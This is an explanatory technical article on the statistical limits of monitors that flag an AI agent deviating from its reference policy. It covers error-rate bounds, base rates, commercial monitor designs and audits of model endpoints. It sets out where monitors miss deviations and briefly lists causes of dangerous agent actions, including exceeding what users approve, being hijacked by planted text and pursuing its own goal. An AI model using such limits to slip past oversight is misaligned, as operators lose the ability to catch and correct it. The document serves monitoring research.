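# Statistical limits on detecting an AI agent's deviation from a reference policy

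## What a behavioural monitor decides and how it can err

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as opening files, running commands, querying databases and sending requests to other software. A behavioural monitor reads the record of those actions and decides whether to raise an alarm, which it should do when the agent no longer behaves as its operator expects. No monitor is always right, because an agent that behaves as expected will occasionally do something odd, and an agent that has changed may still do mostly ordinary things. Information theory sets a minimum on how often a monitor errs. This minimum depends on how much the expected and actual behaviour differ, and it applies equally to a simple count of suspicious actions and to a language model that reads the whole record.

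Some commercial products already include such monitors. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation when the agent may have misread the user's instructions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced in August 2026 that, on several subscription plans, a classifier would check the coding agent's tool calls instead of the agent asking the user to approve them.

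### An agent that calls tools

Suppose an agent does office work by calling software tools. Nearly all its calls are ordinary, such as reading a document or writing a file. The rest are unusual, such as changing access permissions. When the agent behaves as its operator expects, 1% of its calls are unusual. After some change, whatever its cause, 2% are. The calls are independent of one another, a simplification that later sections drop.

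A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The *reference policy* is the one the operator expects the agent to follow, here the one with 1% unusual calls. A *deviation* is any difference between the agent's actual policy and the reference policy. The *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of situations and actions in one run. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes a general form of this setup, in which the agent chooses an action and receives a percept at every time step, and the past actions and percepts make up the history.

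A policy gives probabilities, so a deviation is a difference in those probabilities rather than a difference between two runs. Two runs of 100 calls under the reference policy will contain different numbers of unusual calls 69% of the time, even though the agent has not changed. *The Oversight Gap* (2026), a paper on language models that serve as safety monitors, formalises this in a small theorem. If two clean replays of a task differ with probability δ, a monitor that blocks whenever they differ has a false alarm rate of exactly δ. For the broadest comparison in the paper's experiment, the theory predicted false alarms in 100% of clean cases, but the measured rate was 75.7% because the models did not strictly follow the instruction to block on any difference.

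Under a fixed policy, an agent's calls still depend on the situation, so a rise in unusual calls from 1% to 2% is not necessarily a deviation. If users begin to ask for permission changes twice as often, the share of unusual calls may double even though the agent responds to every request exactly as before. The running example therefore assumes that the mix of situations stays the same and only the agent's responses change.

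A *monitor* is a rule that decides from observed behaviour whether to raise an alarm. Its input is seldom a full record of the run. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), on failures in self-improving agents, treats a deployed check as a function of some representation of the run (selected variables, counters or recorded relationships). If that representation has the same distribution for healthy and failing runs, no monitor restricted to it can tell them apart. In the running example, a log that records the number of calls but not their kind would have this defect. All the figures below assume that the log records the kind of each call.

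### The two error rates

The *false positive rate*, written α, is the probability of an alarm when the agent follows the reference policy. The *false negative rate*, written β, is the probability of no alarm when the agent deviates. The detection rate, also called power, is 1 − β.

The simplest sensible monitor for the running example counts unusual calls in a run and raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold. In a run of 100 calls the expected count is one under the reference policy and two under the deviating policy. The binomial distribution gives the error rates for each threshold:

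| Unusual calls needed for an alarm | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 63.4% | 13.3% |
| 2 or more | 26.4% | 40.3% |
| 3 or more | 7.9% | 67.7% |
| 4 or more | 1.8% | 85.9% |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 94.9% |

Raising the threshold always reduces false alarms but increases misses. None of the five settings works well. To keep false alarms below 2%, an operator must accept missing about six in seven deviating runs. More evidence can reduce both kinds of error. In a run of 1,000 calls, a threshold of 15 gives a false positive rate of 8.2% and a false negative rate of 10.3%. These figures apply when the monitor checks its count once, at the end of the run. A monitor that checks after every call is more likely to raise a false alarm by chance, so it needs a sequential test, which can stop after any observation and still keep its stated false positive rate.

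An operator can compute a monitor's false positive rate from the reference policy alone, but the false negative rate also depends on how the agent deviates. A monitor that raises an alarm at three or more unusual calls in a run of 100 misses 67.7% of runs when each call has a 2% chance of being unusual, but only 11.8% when the chance is 5%. A vendor's single false negative rate therefore applies only to the deviations in the vendor's test set.

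Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* measures the trade-off between false positives, which are benign actions that the classifier blocks, and false negatives, which are dangerous actions that it lets through. A fast first stage is tuned to err towards blocking, and a slower second stage, which reasons before it answers, rechecks whatever the first stage flagged. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of benign actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones, while the full pipeline blocked 0.4% and missed 17%. False positives fell and false negatives rose because the pipeline blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can remove flags but not add them. The trade-off was still favourable, since the second stage upheld about 89% of the correct flags and only about 5% of the mistaken ones.

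The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 real actions, which Anthropic collected from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Treating them as independent draws gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The false positive rate is far more precise because it is based on 10,000 real tool calls.

### How far apart two behaviours are

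Both rates improve when the deviating behaviour is further from the reference, so stating the limits requires a measure of distance. Two measures are common. In both, $P_0$ is the distribution of a single call under the reference policy, and $P_1$ is its distribution under the deviating policy.

The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event:

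$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)=\sup_{A}\,\lvert P_1(A)-P_0(A)\rvert=\tfrac12\sum_x\lvert P_1(x)-P_0(x)\rvert .$$

Here $A$ ranges over all events and $x$ over single outcomes. A call in the running example has two outcomes, unusual and ordinary. The probability of an unusual call is 0.02 under one policy and 0.01 under the other; for an ordinary call the figures are 0.98 and 0.99. Both differ by 0.01, so the total variation distance is 0.01. (Some papers, *The Oversight Gap* among them, leave out the factor of one half and work with a distance twice as large.)

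The definition suits monitoring because "the monitor raises an alarm" is an event, so its probability can differ between the two policies by at most the total variation distance. The next section derives its error bound from this limit. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) restates the same bound for software meant to distinguish machine-written text from human text.

The *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how fast evidence builds up. It starts from the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the observed behaviour under the deviating policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. An unusual call has a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.01 = 2 and an ordinary call one of 0.98/0.99, just under 1. In natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, an unusual call counts 0.693 towards deviation and an ordinary call counts 0.010 against it. One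 unusual call thus outweighs about 68 ordinary ones. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1\,\|\,P_0)=\sum_x P_1(x)\ln\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)} .$$

The distribution named first supplies the weights for the average, and for this reason the result depends on the order. From the actual behaviour to the reference it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1\,\|\,P_0)=0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.01}+0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.99}\approx 0.0039\ \text{nats},$$

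and in the other direction

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_1)=0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.02}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.98}\approx 0.0031\ \text{nats}.$$

Leike notes that KL divergence is not strictly a distance because it is not symmetric, whereas total variation distance is. He uses base-2 logarithms, which give the same quantities in bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

If the agent deviates, each call adds on average 0.0039 nats of evidence against the reference policy, which is the divergence from actual to reference. If the agent follows the reference policy, each call adds on average 0.0031 nats of evidence for it, which is the divergence from reference to actual. These figures are close, but the two directions can differ widely. If instead the reference policy never makes an unusual call and 1% of the deviating policy's calls are unusual, the total variation distance is still 0.01. The divergence from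 reference to actual is then 0.010 nats, but the divergence from actual to reference is infinite, because a single unusual call would prove that the agent does not follow the reference policy. Rare actions that the reference policy never takes are therefore much easier for a monitor to act on than an increase in actions it sometimes takes, even when the total variation distance for a single call is the same.

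### When deviation is rare

The error rates describe how the monitor behaves once it is settled whether the agent deviates. An operator who has just received an alarm has the opposite problem: the alarm is certain and the deviation is not. To get from one to the other one needs the *prevalence*, the share of runs in which the agent deviates, written ρ. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is correct:

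$$\Pr(\text{deviation}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\rho\,(1-\beta)}{\rho\,(1-\beta)+(1-\rho)\,\alpha}.$$

A monitor with a 1% false positive rate and a 90% detection rate would be much better than anything in the table above. If the agent deviates in one run out of 10,000, a million runs include 100 deviating ones, of which this monitor would catch 90. It would also raise 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900 runs, so only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, would be correct.

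The alarm is still informative, since it raises the probability of deviation about ninetyfold, from 0.01% to 0.9%. But for half of all alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%. Raising the detection rate would help little, because even if the monitor caught all 100 deviating runs, only about 1% of its alarms would be correct at the same false positive rate.

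Whether so many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after each one. If one call in 10,000 were dangerous, about 2% of blocks would be correct at the error rates Anthropic measured. That is tolerable in Anthropic's design because a mistaken block usually means the agent has to retry once by another route, and the session halts for a human only after three consecutive blocks or twenty in total. False alarms do more harm when a monitor ends the work. OpenAI tells developers that its interface has no general way to resume a conversation once the monitor has stopped it.

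Another answer is to let a low-effort screen make many mistakes and put more effort into examining what it flags. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a layered system for the company's internal traffic. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, the first layer allows some false alarms so that it misses less, and a language model and then an investigating agent examine what remains. If a second review had the same error rates as the monitor above and made its errors independently, 45% of the alarms that survived both would be correct, but the detection rate would fall to 81%. Independence is a strong assumption when both stages read the same record.

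Low prevalence also makes misses hard to measure. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first layer on for further review, to find behaviour that the layer may have missed. In the example of a million runs, the monitor passes about 990,000, of which ten are deviating, so a 5% sample would contain an average of half a deviating run. This helps to explain why OpenAI, as SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026, could not yet confidently measure its false negative rate on open-ended real traffic and looked to targeted evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the system). These tests supply deviating runs, which are rare in ordinary traffic, but the testers choose which runs to include.

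### Deviation, harm and intent

An alarm can lead people to conclude more than the statistics support. The bounds in the following sections concern only whether the agent's behaviour differs from the reference, not whether the difference does harm or whether anyone or anything intended it.

A deviation can be harmless. The agent in the running example may make twice as many permission changes because a software update made it clean up after itself, and its users may welcome this. An agent can also cause harm without deviating. If the reference policy deletes the wrong files once in a thousand runs, an agent that follows it faithfully will do so too, and a perfect monitor of deviation will not flag it. Judging harm requires facts that the frequencies of actions do not contain, above all what the user permitted. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had correctly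 recognised the danger, such as a deletion, but had misjudged whether the user's consent covered it. OpenAI leaves this judgement to the customer. Its help page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells users to compare the findings with what they meant the agent to do, and adds that a pause does not necessarily mean the agent made a mistake.

A count of actions reveals even less about intent. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it goes beyond what the user would approve in an effort to help, it misjudges how far the effects reach, planted text in a file or web page hijacks it, or it pursues a goal of its own. The company says it does not currently see the last of these in practice. Its classifier blocks the action in all four cases. Similarly, the 2% of unusual calls in the running example produces the same total variation distance and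 KL divergence from the reference whether a bug, an attacker or the agent's own aims caused them. To find the cause, an investigator has to look at other evidence, such as the agent's recorded reasoning or the documents it read before it acted.

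## One run judged against a fully known reference

A monitor is most likely to detect a deviation when its builder knows exactly both the reference policy and the policy the agent may be following instead, and when the log covers the whole run. Few real monitors have this much information, but the limits in this case still apply to them, because a monitor with more information can run any test that a monitor with less can.

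Let $R_0$ be the distribution of the complete record of a run under the reference policy and $R_1$ its distribution under the deviating policy. In the running example a record is a string of independent calls, of which 1% are unusual under $R_0$ and 2% under $R_1$.

### The best possible monitor

A monitor sorts all possible records into those that raise an alarm and those that do not. A run of 100 calls has $2^{100}$ possible records, so nobody could compare every way of sorting them. In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed that a builder only needs to consider monitors that compute the likelihood ratio of the record, $L(x)=R_1(x)/R_0(x)$, and raise an alarm when it reaches a threshold $\Delta$. Their result, the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, is that any other monitor with a lower rate of one error than a monitor of this kind has a higher rate of the other.

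Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, gives a short proof. Let $T(x)$ be 1 if the likelihood-ratio monitor raises an alarm on record $x$ and 0 if it does not, and let $T'$ be any rival. Then for every record

$$\bigl(T(x)-T'(x)\bigr)\bigl(R_1(x)-\Delta R_0(x)\bigr)\ge 0 .$$

Where the likelihood ratio reaches $\Delta$, $T(x)$ is 1 and neither factor can be negative. Everywhere else $T(x)$ is 0 and neither factor can be positive. Summing over all records turns the probabilities into error rates:

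$$\beta'-\beta\;\ge\;\Delta\,(\alpha-\alpha') .$$

If another test has a false positive rate one percentage point lower than the test with threshold $\Delta$, its false negative rate is therefore at least $\Delta$ percentage points higher.

If calls are independent, a run of $n$ calls of which $k$ are unusual has the likelihood ratio $2^k(0.98/0.99)^{n-k}$. For a given $n$, this ratio depends only on $k$ and rises with it, so counting unusual calls is the best possible monitor for this example. For an alarm at three or more unusual calls in 100, the threshold $\Delta$ is 2.99. Any other rule using the same log that lowers the false alarm rate by one percentage point must raise the miss rate by at least 2.99 points.

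A monitor that counts unusual calls can have only certain false positive rates, such as 7.9% if it raises an alarm at three or more calls and 1.8% if it does so at four or more. To reach exactly 5%, it would always raise an alarm at four or more and do so at random in about 52% of the runs with exactly three. This randomised monitor misses 76.4% of deviating runs. The same proof covers randomised monitors, so no monitor with a 5% false positive rate can miss fewer.

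Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) note in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* that earlier work has completely characterised the error of the optimal test for a single observation and in the limit of infinitely many. An agent's run of a few hundred or a few thousand steps falls between these cases, where calculating the error exactly is often impractical and we have to bound it instead.

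### The smallest possible sum of errors

The sum of the two error rates has an exact minimum. Let $A$ be the set of records on which a monitor raises an alarm. Its false positive rate is $R_0(A)$ and its false negative rate is $1-R_1(A)$, so

$$\alpha+\beta = 1-\bigl(R_1(A)-R_0(A)\bigr)\;\ge\;1-\mathrm{TV}(R_1,R_0),$$

by the definition of total variation distance. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever $R_1(x)\ge R_0(x)$ collects every record that adds to the difference and none that reduces it. It attains the minimum, which means that

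$$\min(\alpha+\beta)=1-\mathrm{TV}(R_1,R_0)=\sum_x \min\{R_0(x),R_1(x)\}.$$

The last expression is the overlap of the two distributions. For 100 calls, the best threshold is two unusual calls, with error rates of 26.4% and 40.3%. These add up to 0.667, so the total variation distance is 0.333. For a monitor that ignores the log and raises an alarm on a fixed share of runs, the error rates add up to exactly 1.

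Tulsiani points out that half the sum of the two error probabilities is the probability of a wrong verdict when deviation and normal behaviour are equally likely. For the best monitor of 100 calls, this is 33%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. He adds that a weighted sum is the right quantity to minimise when an operator cares more about one error than the other. The two errors also carry different weights when deviation is rare. If one run in 10,000 deviates, the monitor with the fewest wrong verdicts raises an alarm only when the likelihood ratio reaches 9,999, which takes 15 unusual calls out of 100. A deviating run contains two on average, so that monitor almost never raises an alarm. Minimising wrong verdicts overall is therefore a poor aim for an operator who wants to catch rare deviations.

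### From single steps to a whole run

The total variation distance of a whole run is hard to compute because it does not follow simply from the distances of single steps. In the running example, it is 0.01 for one call, 0.087 for ten, 0.333 for 100 and 0.815 for 1,000. *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* therefore bounds the error using divergences that have a simple rule for repeated observations, such as the KL divergence. The KL divergences of independent calls add up, so 100 calls at 0.0039 nats each give 0.39 nats.

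The *chain rule* extends this to runs whose steps depend on the past. Let $h_t$ be everything that precedes the agent's action at step $t$, including the current situation, and let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be the reference and deviating policies. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(R_1\,\|\,R_0)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{R_1}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_1(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid h_t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

To derive it, we write the probability of a record as a product, with one factor for each action and one for each response of the files, users and programs around the agent. These respond to a given action in the same way under either policy, so their factors cancel in the likelihood ratio. The logarithm of the remaining product is a sum, and its average under $R_1$ is the formula above. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, prove the rule for general distributions.

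The expectation is taken over the histories that the agent actually meets. Suppose the agent deviates from the reference only in the call just after another program refuses a request, where its chance of an unusual call is 2% instead of 1%. If a run of 100 calls contains five such moments on average, only those five contribute, so the divergence of the run is about a twentieth of what it would be if every call differed in this way. The divergence in the opposite direction, from reference to actual, has the same form but averages over the histories that arise under the reference policy. The two directions can therefore differ a great deal if the deviation leads the agent into situations that the reference policy seldom meets.

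Comparing action frequencies at each step, without the history, is no substitute for the chain rule. Suppose the reference policy strictly alternates between reading and writing, with a random start, and the deviating agent tosses a fair coin before each call. Both read half the time at every position in the run, so their frequencies match. The chain rule gives a divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats from reference to actual at every call after the first, because the reference policy's last action determines its next one. Polyanskiy and Wu also give the opposite case, in which a step repeats the one before it under both distributions, so a step-by-step sum counts the same evidence twice.

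### What a summary can lose

Monitors often work from something less than the full record, such as a summary, a redacted log or the result of a rule check. Deriving these from the record cannot increase the divergence. This result is called the *data-processing inequality*, and it follows from the chain rule. Let $X$ be the record and $Y$ whatever the monitor derives from it by a fixed procedure, which may include chance. Given $X$, $Y$ has the same distribution under either policy, so the divergence of the pair equals that of $X$ alone. It also equals the divergence of $Y$ plus whatever $X$ still contributes once $Y$ is known, which cannot be negative. The divergence of $Y$ is therefore at most that of $X$. The same holds for total variation distance, since every event that a monitor can define on the summary is also an event in the full record.

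In the running example, summarizing a run by its number of unusual calls loses no information, because the likelihood ratio depends only on that number. Statisticians call such a summary a *sufficient statistic*. A rule that checks only whether the run contained any unusual call keeps 0.17 of the 0.31 nats of divergence from reference to actual. Its error rates sum to 0.77, compared with 0.67 for the count.

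A verdict from a language model that reads the log is another such derivation. The model may find evidence that a simple rule misses, but no more than the log contains. If it also reads the agent's recorded reasoning, the bounds apply to that larger record, whose divergence may be larger.

### Pinsker and Bretagnolle–Huber

Turning a KL divergence into a limit on the error rates requires an inequality between KL divergence and total variation distance. *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) proves and compares the two inequalities in common use.

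*Pinsker's inequality* starts from the verdict. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm with probability $a$ under one policy and $b$ under the other. The KL divergence between these two-outcome distributions is

$$\int_b^a\frac{a-x}{x(1-x)}\,dx\;\ge\;4\int_b^a(a-x)\,dx=2(a-b)^2,$$

because $x(1-x)$ is never more than one quarter. By the data-processing inequality the divergence of the whole record is at least as large. Choosing the alarm rule with the greatest difference between $a$ and $b$ gives $\mathrm{KL}\ge 2\,\mathrm{TV}^2$, and so

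$$\alpha+\beta\;\ge\;1-\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

Leike states the inequality conditional on the history so far, so a monitor that starts partway through a run can apply it to the rest. The right-hand side reaches zero at a divergence of 2 nats, and beyond that the inequality rules nothing out.

The *Bretagnolle–Huber inequality*, which J. Bretagnolle and C. Huber published in 1978, never becomes empty while the divergence is finite. Its proof starts from the overlap. The sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each record is $1-\mathrm{TV}$, and the sum of the larger is $1+\mathrm{TV}$. Hence

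$$(1-\mathrm{TV})(1+\mathrm{TV})\;\ge\;\Bigl(\sum_x\sqrt{R_0(x)R_1(x)}\Bigr)^2\;\ge\;e^{-\mathrm{KL}} .$$

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second is Jensen's inequality, by which the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Since $1+\mathrm{TV}$ is at most 2,

$$\alpha+\beta\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,e^{-\mathrm{KL}} .$$

This short form is weak for small divergences. When the two policies are identical, it guarantees only that the sum is at least one half, though the true value is 1. Canonne prefers the form before the last step, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, whose bound on total variation distance is never worse than Pinsker's by more than a factor of $\sqrt2$. *On $f$-Divergences* (2018) reports that Pinsker's inequality is tighter below 1.594 nats and this form of Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter above. Sharper versions of both exist, and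 *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) derives some of them by the same reduction to two outcomes that proves Pinsker's inequality.

Total variation distance is symmetric, so both inequalities hold with either direction of the KL divergence. For the sum of the errors, the smaller of the two gives the stronger limit. In the running example that is the divergence from reference to actual, 0.00312 nats per call. Multiplied by the number of calls, it gives these lower limits on the sum of the error rates:

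| Calls in the run | KL, reference to actual (nats) | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber, short form | Exact smallest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.312 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 3.119 | empty | 0.022 | 0.185 |

At 100 calls, Pinsker's inequality gives a limit close to the exact value. With the larger divergence, from actual to reference, it would give only 0.56. At 1,000 calls, Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit, and Bretagnolle–Huber gives one about one-eighth of what the best monitor achieves. That monitor raises an alarm at 15 or more unusual calls.

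Most of that gap arises in the Jensen step. The sum in the middle of the proof, $\sum_x\sqrt{R_0(x)R_1(x)}$, is the *Hellinger affinity*. The affinity of a series of independent calls is the product of the affinities of each call, so 0.99913 for one call becomes 0.419 for 1,000 calls. Polyanskiy and Wu use the affinity to bound the smallest sum of errors from both sides, here between 0.09 and 0.42. The upper bound is more useful to an operator because it guarantees that some monitor has a sum of errors of at most 0.42.

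An operator can use the same calculation to find how long a run must be. Suppose the two error rates must add up to at most 2%. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality implies that at least 1,032 calls are necessary, and the affinity raises this minimum to 1,854. The affinity also implies that 4,492 calls are enough. A normal approximation to the counts puts the actual requirement at about 3,100. These figures assume the operator fixes the run's length in advance, so they don't give the average time to detection for a monitor that may stop early.

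### When false alarms must be rare

A lower bound on the sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate can greatly understate the miss rate when the false positive rate has to be low. At 100 calls the sum is at least 0.667, so a monitor with a 1% false positive rate must miss at least 65.7% of deviating runs. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the true minimum, 91.0%.

Applying the data-processing inequality to the verdict itself closes much of this gap. A verdict has two outcomes, with alarm probabilities $1-\beta$ and $\alpha$, and its divergence cannot exceed that of the run:

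$$(1-\beta)\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}+\beta\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(R_1\,\|\,R_0).$$

When $\alpha$ is 1% and the right side of the inequality is 0.39 nats, the false negative rate must be at least 81%. In this case the larger divergence, from actual to reference, gives the stronger limit, since the corresponding inequality with the smaller divergence gives only 70%. *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region* (2025) proves a general lower bound on the whole trade-off between the false positive and false negative rates. Limits based on total variation distance and KL divergence are special cases of this bound.

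For very long runs of independent steps, the divergence from actual to reference is exactly the fastest exponential rate at which the false positive rate can fall while the false negative rate still goes to zero (*A Finite-Sample Strong Converse for Binary Hypothesis Testing via (Reverse) Rényi Divergence*, 2026). The paper notes that most results of this kind hold only in the limit, which is why finite runs need the inequalities above.

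### Why a large divergence does not ensure detection

The inequalities give only a lower limit on the sum of a monitor's error rates. If the KL divergence of a run is 0.02 nats, every monitor's error rates add up to at least 0.9. If the divergence is 50 nats, the lower limit is practically zero, but this does not guarantee that any monitor performs well.

Suppose an agent following the reference policy never switches off the audit log, while the deviating agent does so in one run out of 1,000 and otherwise behaves identically. The KL divergence from actual to reference is infinite, as it is whenever an agent sometimes takes an action that the reference policy excludes, but the total variation distance is only 0.001. The best monitor raises an alarm whenever the agent switches off the log. It has no false alarms, but it misses 999 out of 1,000 runs by the deviating agent.

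In the other direction the divergence is $\ln(1/0.999)$, or about 0.001 nats, and Pinsker's inequality correctly gives a sum of at least 0.978. It is therefore useful to compute both directions. Leike's thesis states that the divergence over a fixed number of steps is always finite when each step has finitely many possible symbols, but this holds only if the reference policy gives nonzero probability to everything the agent may do.

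The problem remains even when no action is impossible under the reference. *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2024) constructs a reference distribution that is a narrow bell curve and a second distribution that is the same except that, with probability $p$, the value comes from a much wider curve. The total variation distance is at most $p$, while the KL divergence is at least $1/(2\sqrt p)-1.22$. With $p$ at one in 10,000, the divergence exceeds 48 nats, yet the best monitor's error rates still add up to at least 0.9999. The divergence is large because the rare values from the wide curve are extremely improbable under the reference, so their likelihood ratios are enormous.

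A large divergence guarantees a minimum total variation distance when no outcome is too improbable. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives the bound $\mathrm{KL}\le(2/\eta)\,\mathrm{TV}^2$ when the reference assigns every outcome a probability of at least $\eta$. *Polynomial Context-Truncation Sensitivity in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), a paper on compressing the stored context of language models, needs a similar minimum probability and states that smoothing the probabilities is not a substitute. In the running example, the minimum is 1% for a single call. For a run of 100 calls, the least likely record consists entirely of unusual calls and has probability $10^{-200}$, which makes the inequality useless. An operator who wants to guarantee detection should therefore compute the run's total variation distance or Hellinger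 affinity.

### What the calculation assumes

The lower limits on error hold for a given pair of policies even if nobody knows what those policies are. Building a monitor that attains them is much more demanding, and the running example assumes four conditions that are hard to meet in practice.

This test assumes a single known reference. If the operator would also accept an agent with 1.5% unusual calls, for instance because the share varies harmlessly between versions, the alarm at 15 or more in 1,000 would go off in over half of that agent's runs. The acceptable behaviours then form a *composite null*, and the monitor must control its false positive rate for every one of them.

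Counting unusual calls works here because the builder also knows that deviation means more of them. If an agent stopped making unusual calls, a run of 1,000 calls would contain none. This happens in only 0.004% of runs under the reference policy, so it would be strong evidence of deviation, but the monitor would not raise an alarm.

The conditional probabilities must also be correct for every history the agent meets. Small errors accumulate over the run just as real evidence does. If the true share of unusual calls under the reference policy is 1.2% and the builder believes it is 1%, the false positive rate at 1,000 calls is 22.7% instead of 8.2%. Probabilities estimated from past runs will contain errors of this kind.

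Finally, the log must record the behaviour that differs. If a deviating agent makes the same calls as the reference policy but writes different text into the files, the divergence between the two is zero in a log that records only call types. The false-alarm and miss rates of any monitor that reads only this log then add up to at least 1, however long the run.

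## A language model service compared with its published weights

Some developers publish the *weights* of their language models, the numbers that determine what a model writes. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, and many companies sell access to it through an *endpoint*, an internet address that takes a prompt and returns text. A provider can cut its costs by *quantising* the weights (storing each number in fewer bits) or by answering some requests with a cheaper model. A single response would seldom reveal the change, but a customer can send many prompts and compare the responses with those of the published model.

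Here the published model is the reference policy, a prompt is the situation and a response is the action. The customer knows less than the monitor in the previous section, because the provider could have changed the model in many ways and there is no single deviating distribution from which to compute a likelihood ratio. The reference distribution is also too large to write out, since 25 prompts with responses of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) allow about $5\times10^{256}$ combinations of prompt and response. The customer can only draw samples from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. These samples are nearly independent because each request starts a new conversation.

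### The two-sample test

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies such a test to language model services. The null hypothesis is that the service gives every response to every prompt the same probability as the reference does.

Counting identical responses would not get far, because two long responses are rarely identical even when the same model wrote both. The test therefore uses a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two responses are. The kernel that worked best comes from the *Hamming distance*, the number of positions at which two strings differ. It counts the positions at which they agree:

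$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf 1\{y_i=y'_i\}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the token at position $i$ of response $y$, and $L$ is the maximum length. The term $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. The test compares only responses to the same prompt.

The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, between the reference $P$ and the service $Q$ combines three averages of this score:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}\,k(y,y')+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\;y'\sim Q}\,k(y,y').$$

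The first average is the similarity between two reference responses, the second is the similarity between two service responses, and the third is the similarity between one response from each. If the service runs the reference model unchanged, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

In the running example, a call is unusual with probability 1% under the reference policy and 2% under the deviating one. Two reference calls match with probability 0.9802, two deviating calls with 0.9608, and one of each with 0.9704. The MMD is therefore 0.9802 + 0.9608 − 2 × 0.9704 = 0.0002. This equals the sum of the squared differences in the probabilities of the two outcomes, 0.01² + 0.01². For longer responses, the Hamming kernel sums these squared differences over all positions.

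Even for an honest service, an MMD estimate from a finite sample is seldom exactly zero, so the auditor has to know how large it can get by chance. A *permutation test* pools the responses, randomly relabels them as "reference" or "service", and recomputes the MMD many times. If the two sources are identical, the true labels are equivalent to another random labelling, so the real estimate falls in the top 5% of the relabelled estimates at most 5% of the time. An auditor who can sample freely from the reference can instead repeatedly draw both sets from it, as Gao and colleagues did in their main experiments.

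### The first audit of commercial services

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves. They asked five open models, and altered versions of them, to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages. The altered versions stored the weights in 4, 8 or 16 bits instead of 32, or added a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The Hamming test had a median detection rate of 77.4%, with an average of ten samples per prompt from each source and a false positive rate of 5%.

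The detection rate varied widely between models. The test detected the 8-bit version of Llama-3 70B in every trial, but it detected the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B in only 8% of trials, barely above the false positive rate. It was also poor at detecting 16-bit (half-precision) weights. It was much better at detecting replacement with a different model, and it caught every swap between model families even in a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens.

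The test was then applied to 31 commercial endpoints through which nine providers offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. It flagged 11 of the endpoints, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints were far from the reference. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B, for example, had an estimated MMD of 0.03 on the Wikipedia task, about the same as GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different model.

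### Honest services that differ from the reference

An honest provider can fail this test for several reasons.

The *temperature* is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. When Gao and colleagues changed it from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5, their test detected the change in at least 97% of trials. A provider with a different default temperature would therefore fail the audit even if it ran exactly the published weights.

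Serving software can have the same effect. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the Hamming test on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, and it raised an alarm in every trial. They traced this to a missing space at the start of each response, which misaligned the text with the reference. When they restored the space, the alarm rate fell to 21%. Their own test ranks each service response among 100 reference responses to the same prompt by how improbable its tokens are under the reference model, without comparing the texts position by position. If the models are identical, every rank is equally likely. With the space still missing, this test raised an alarm in 19% of trials.

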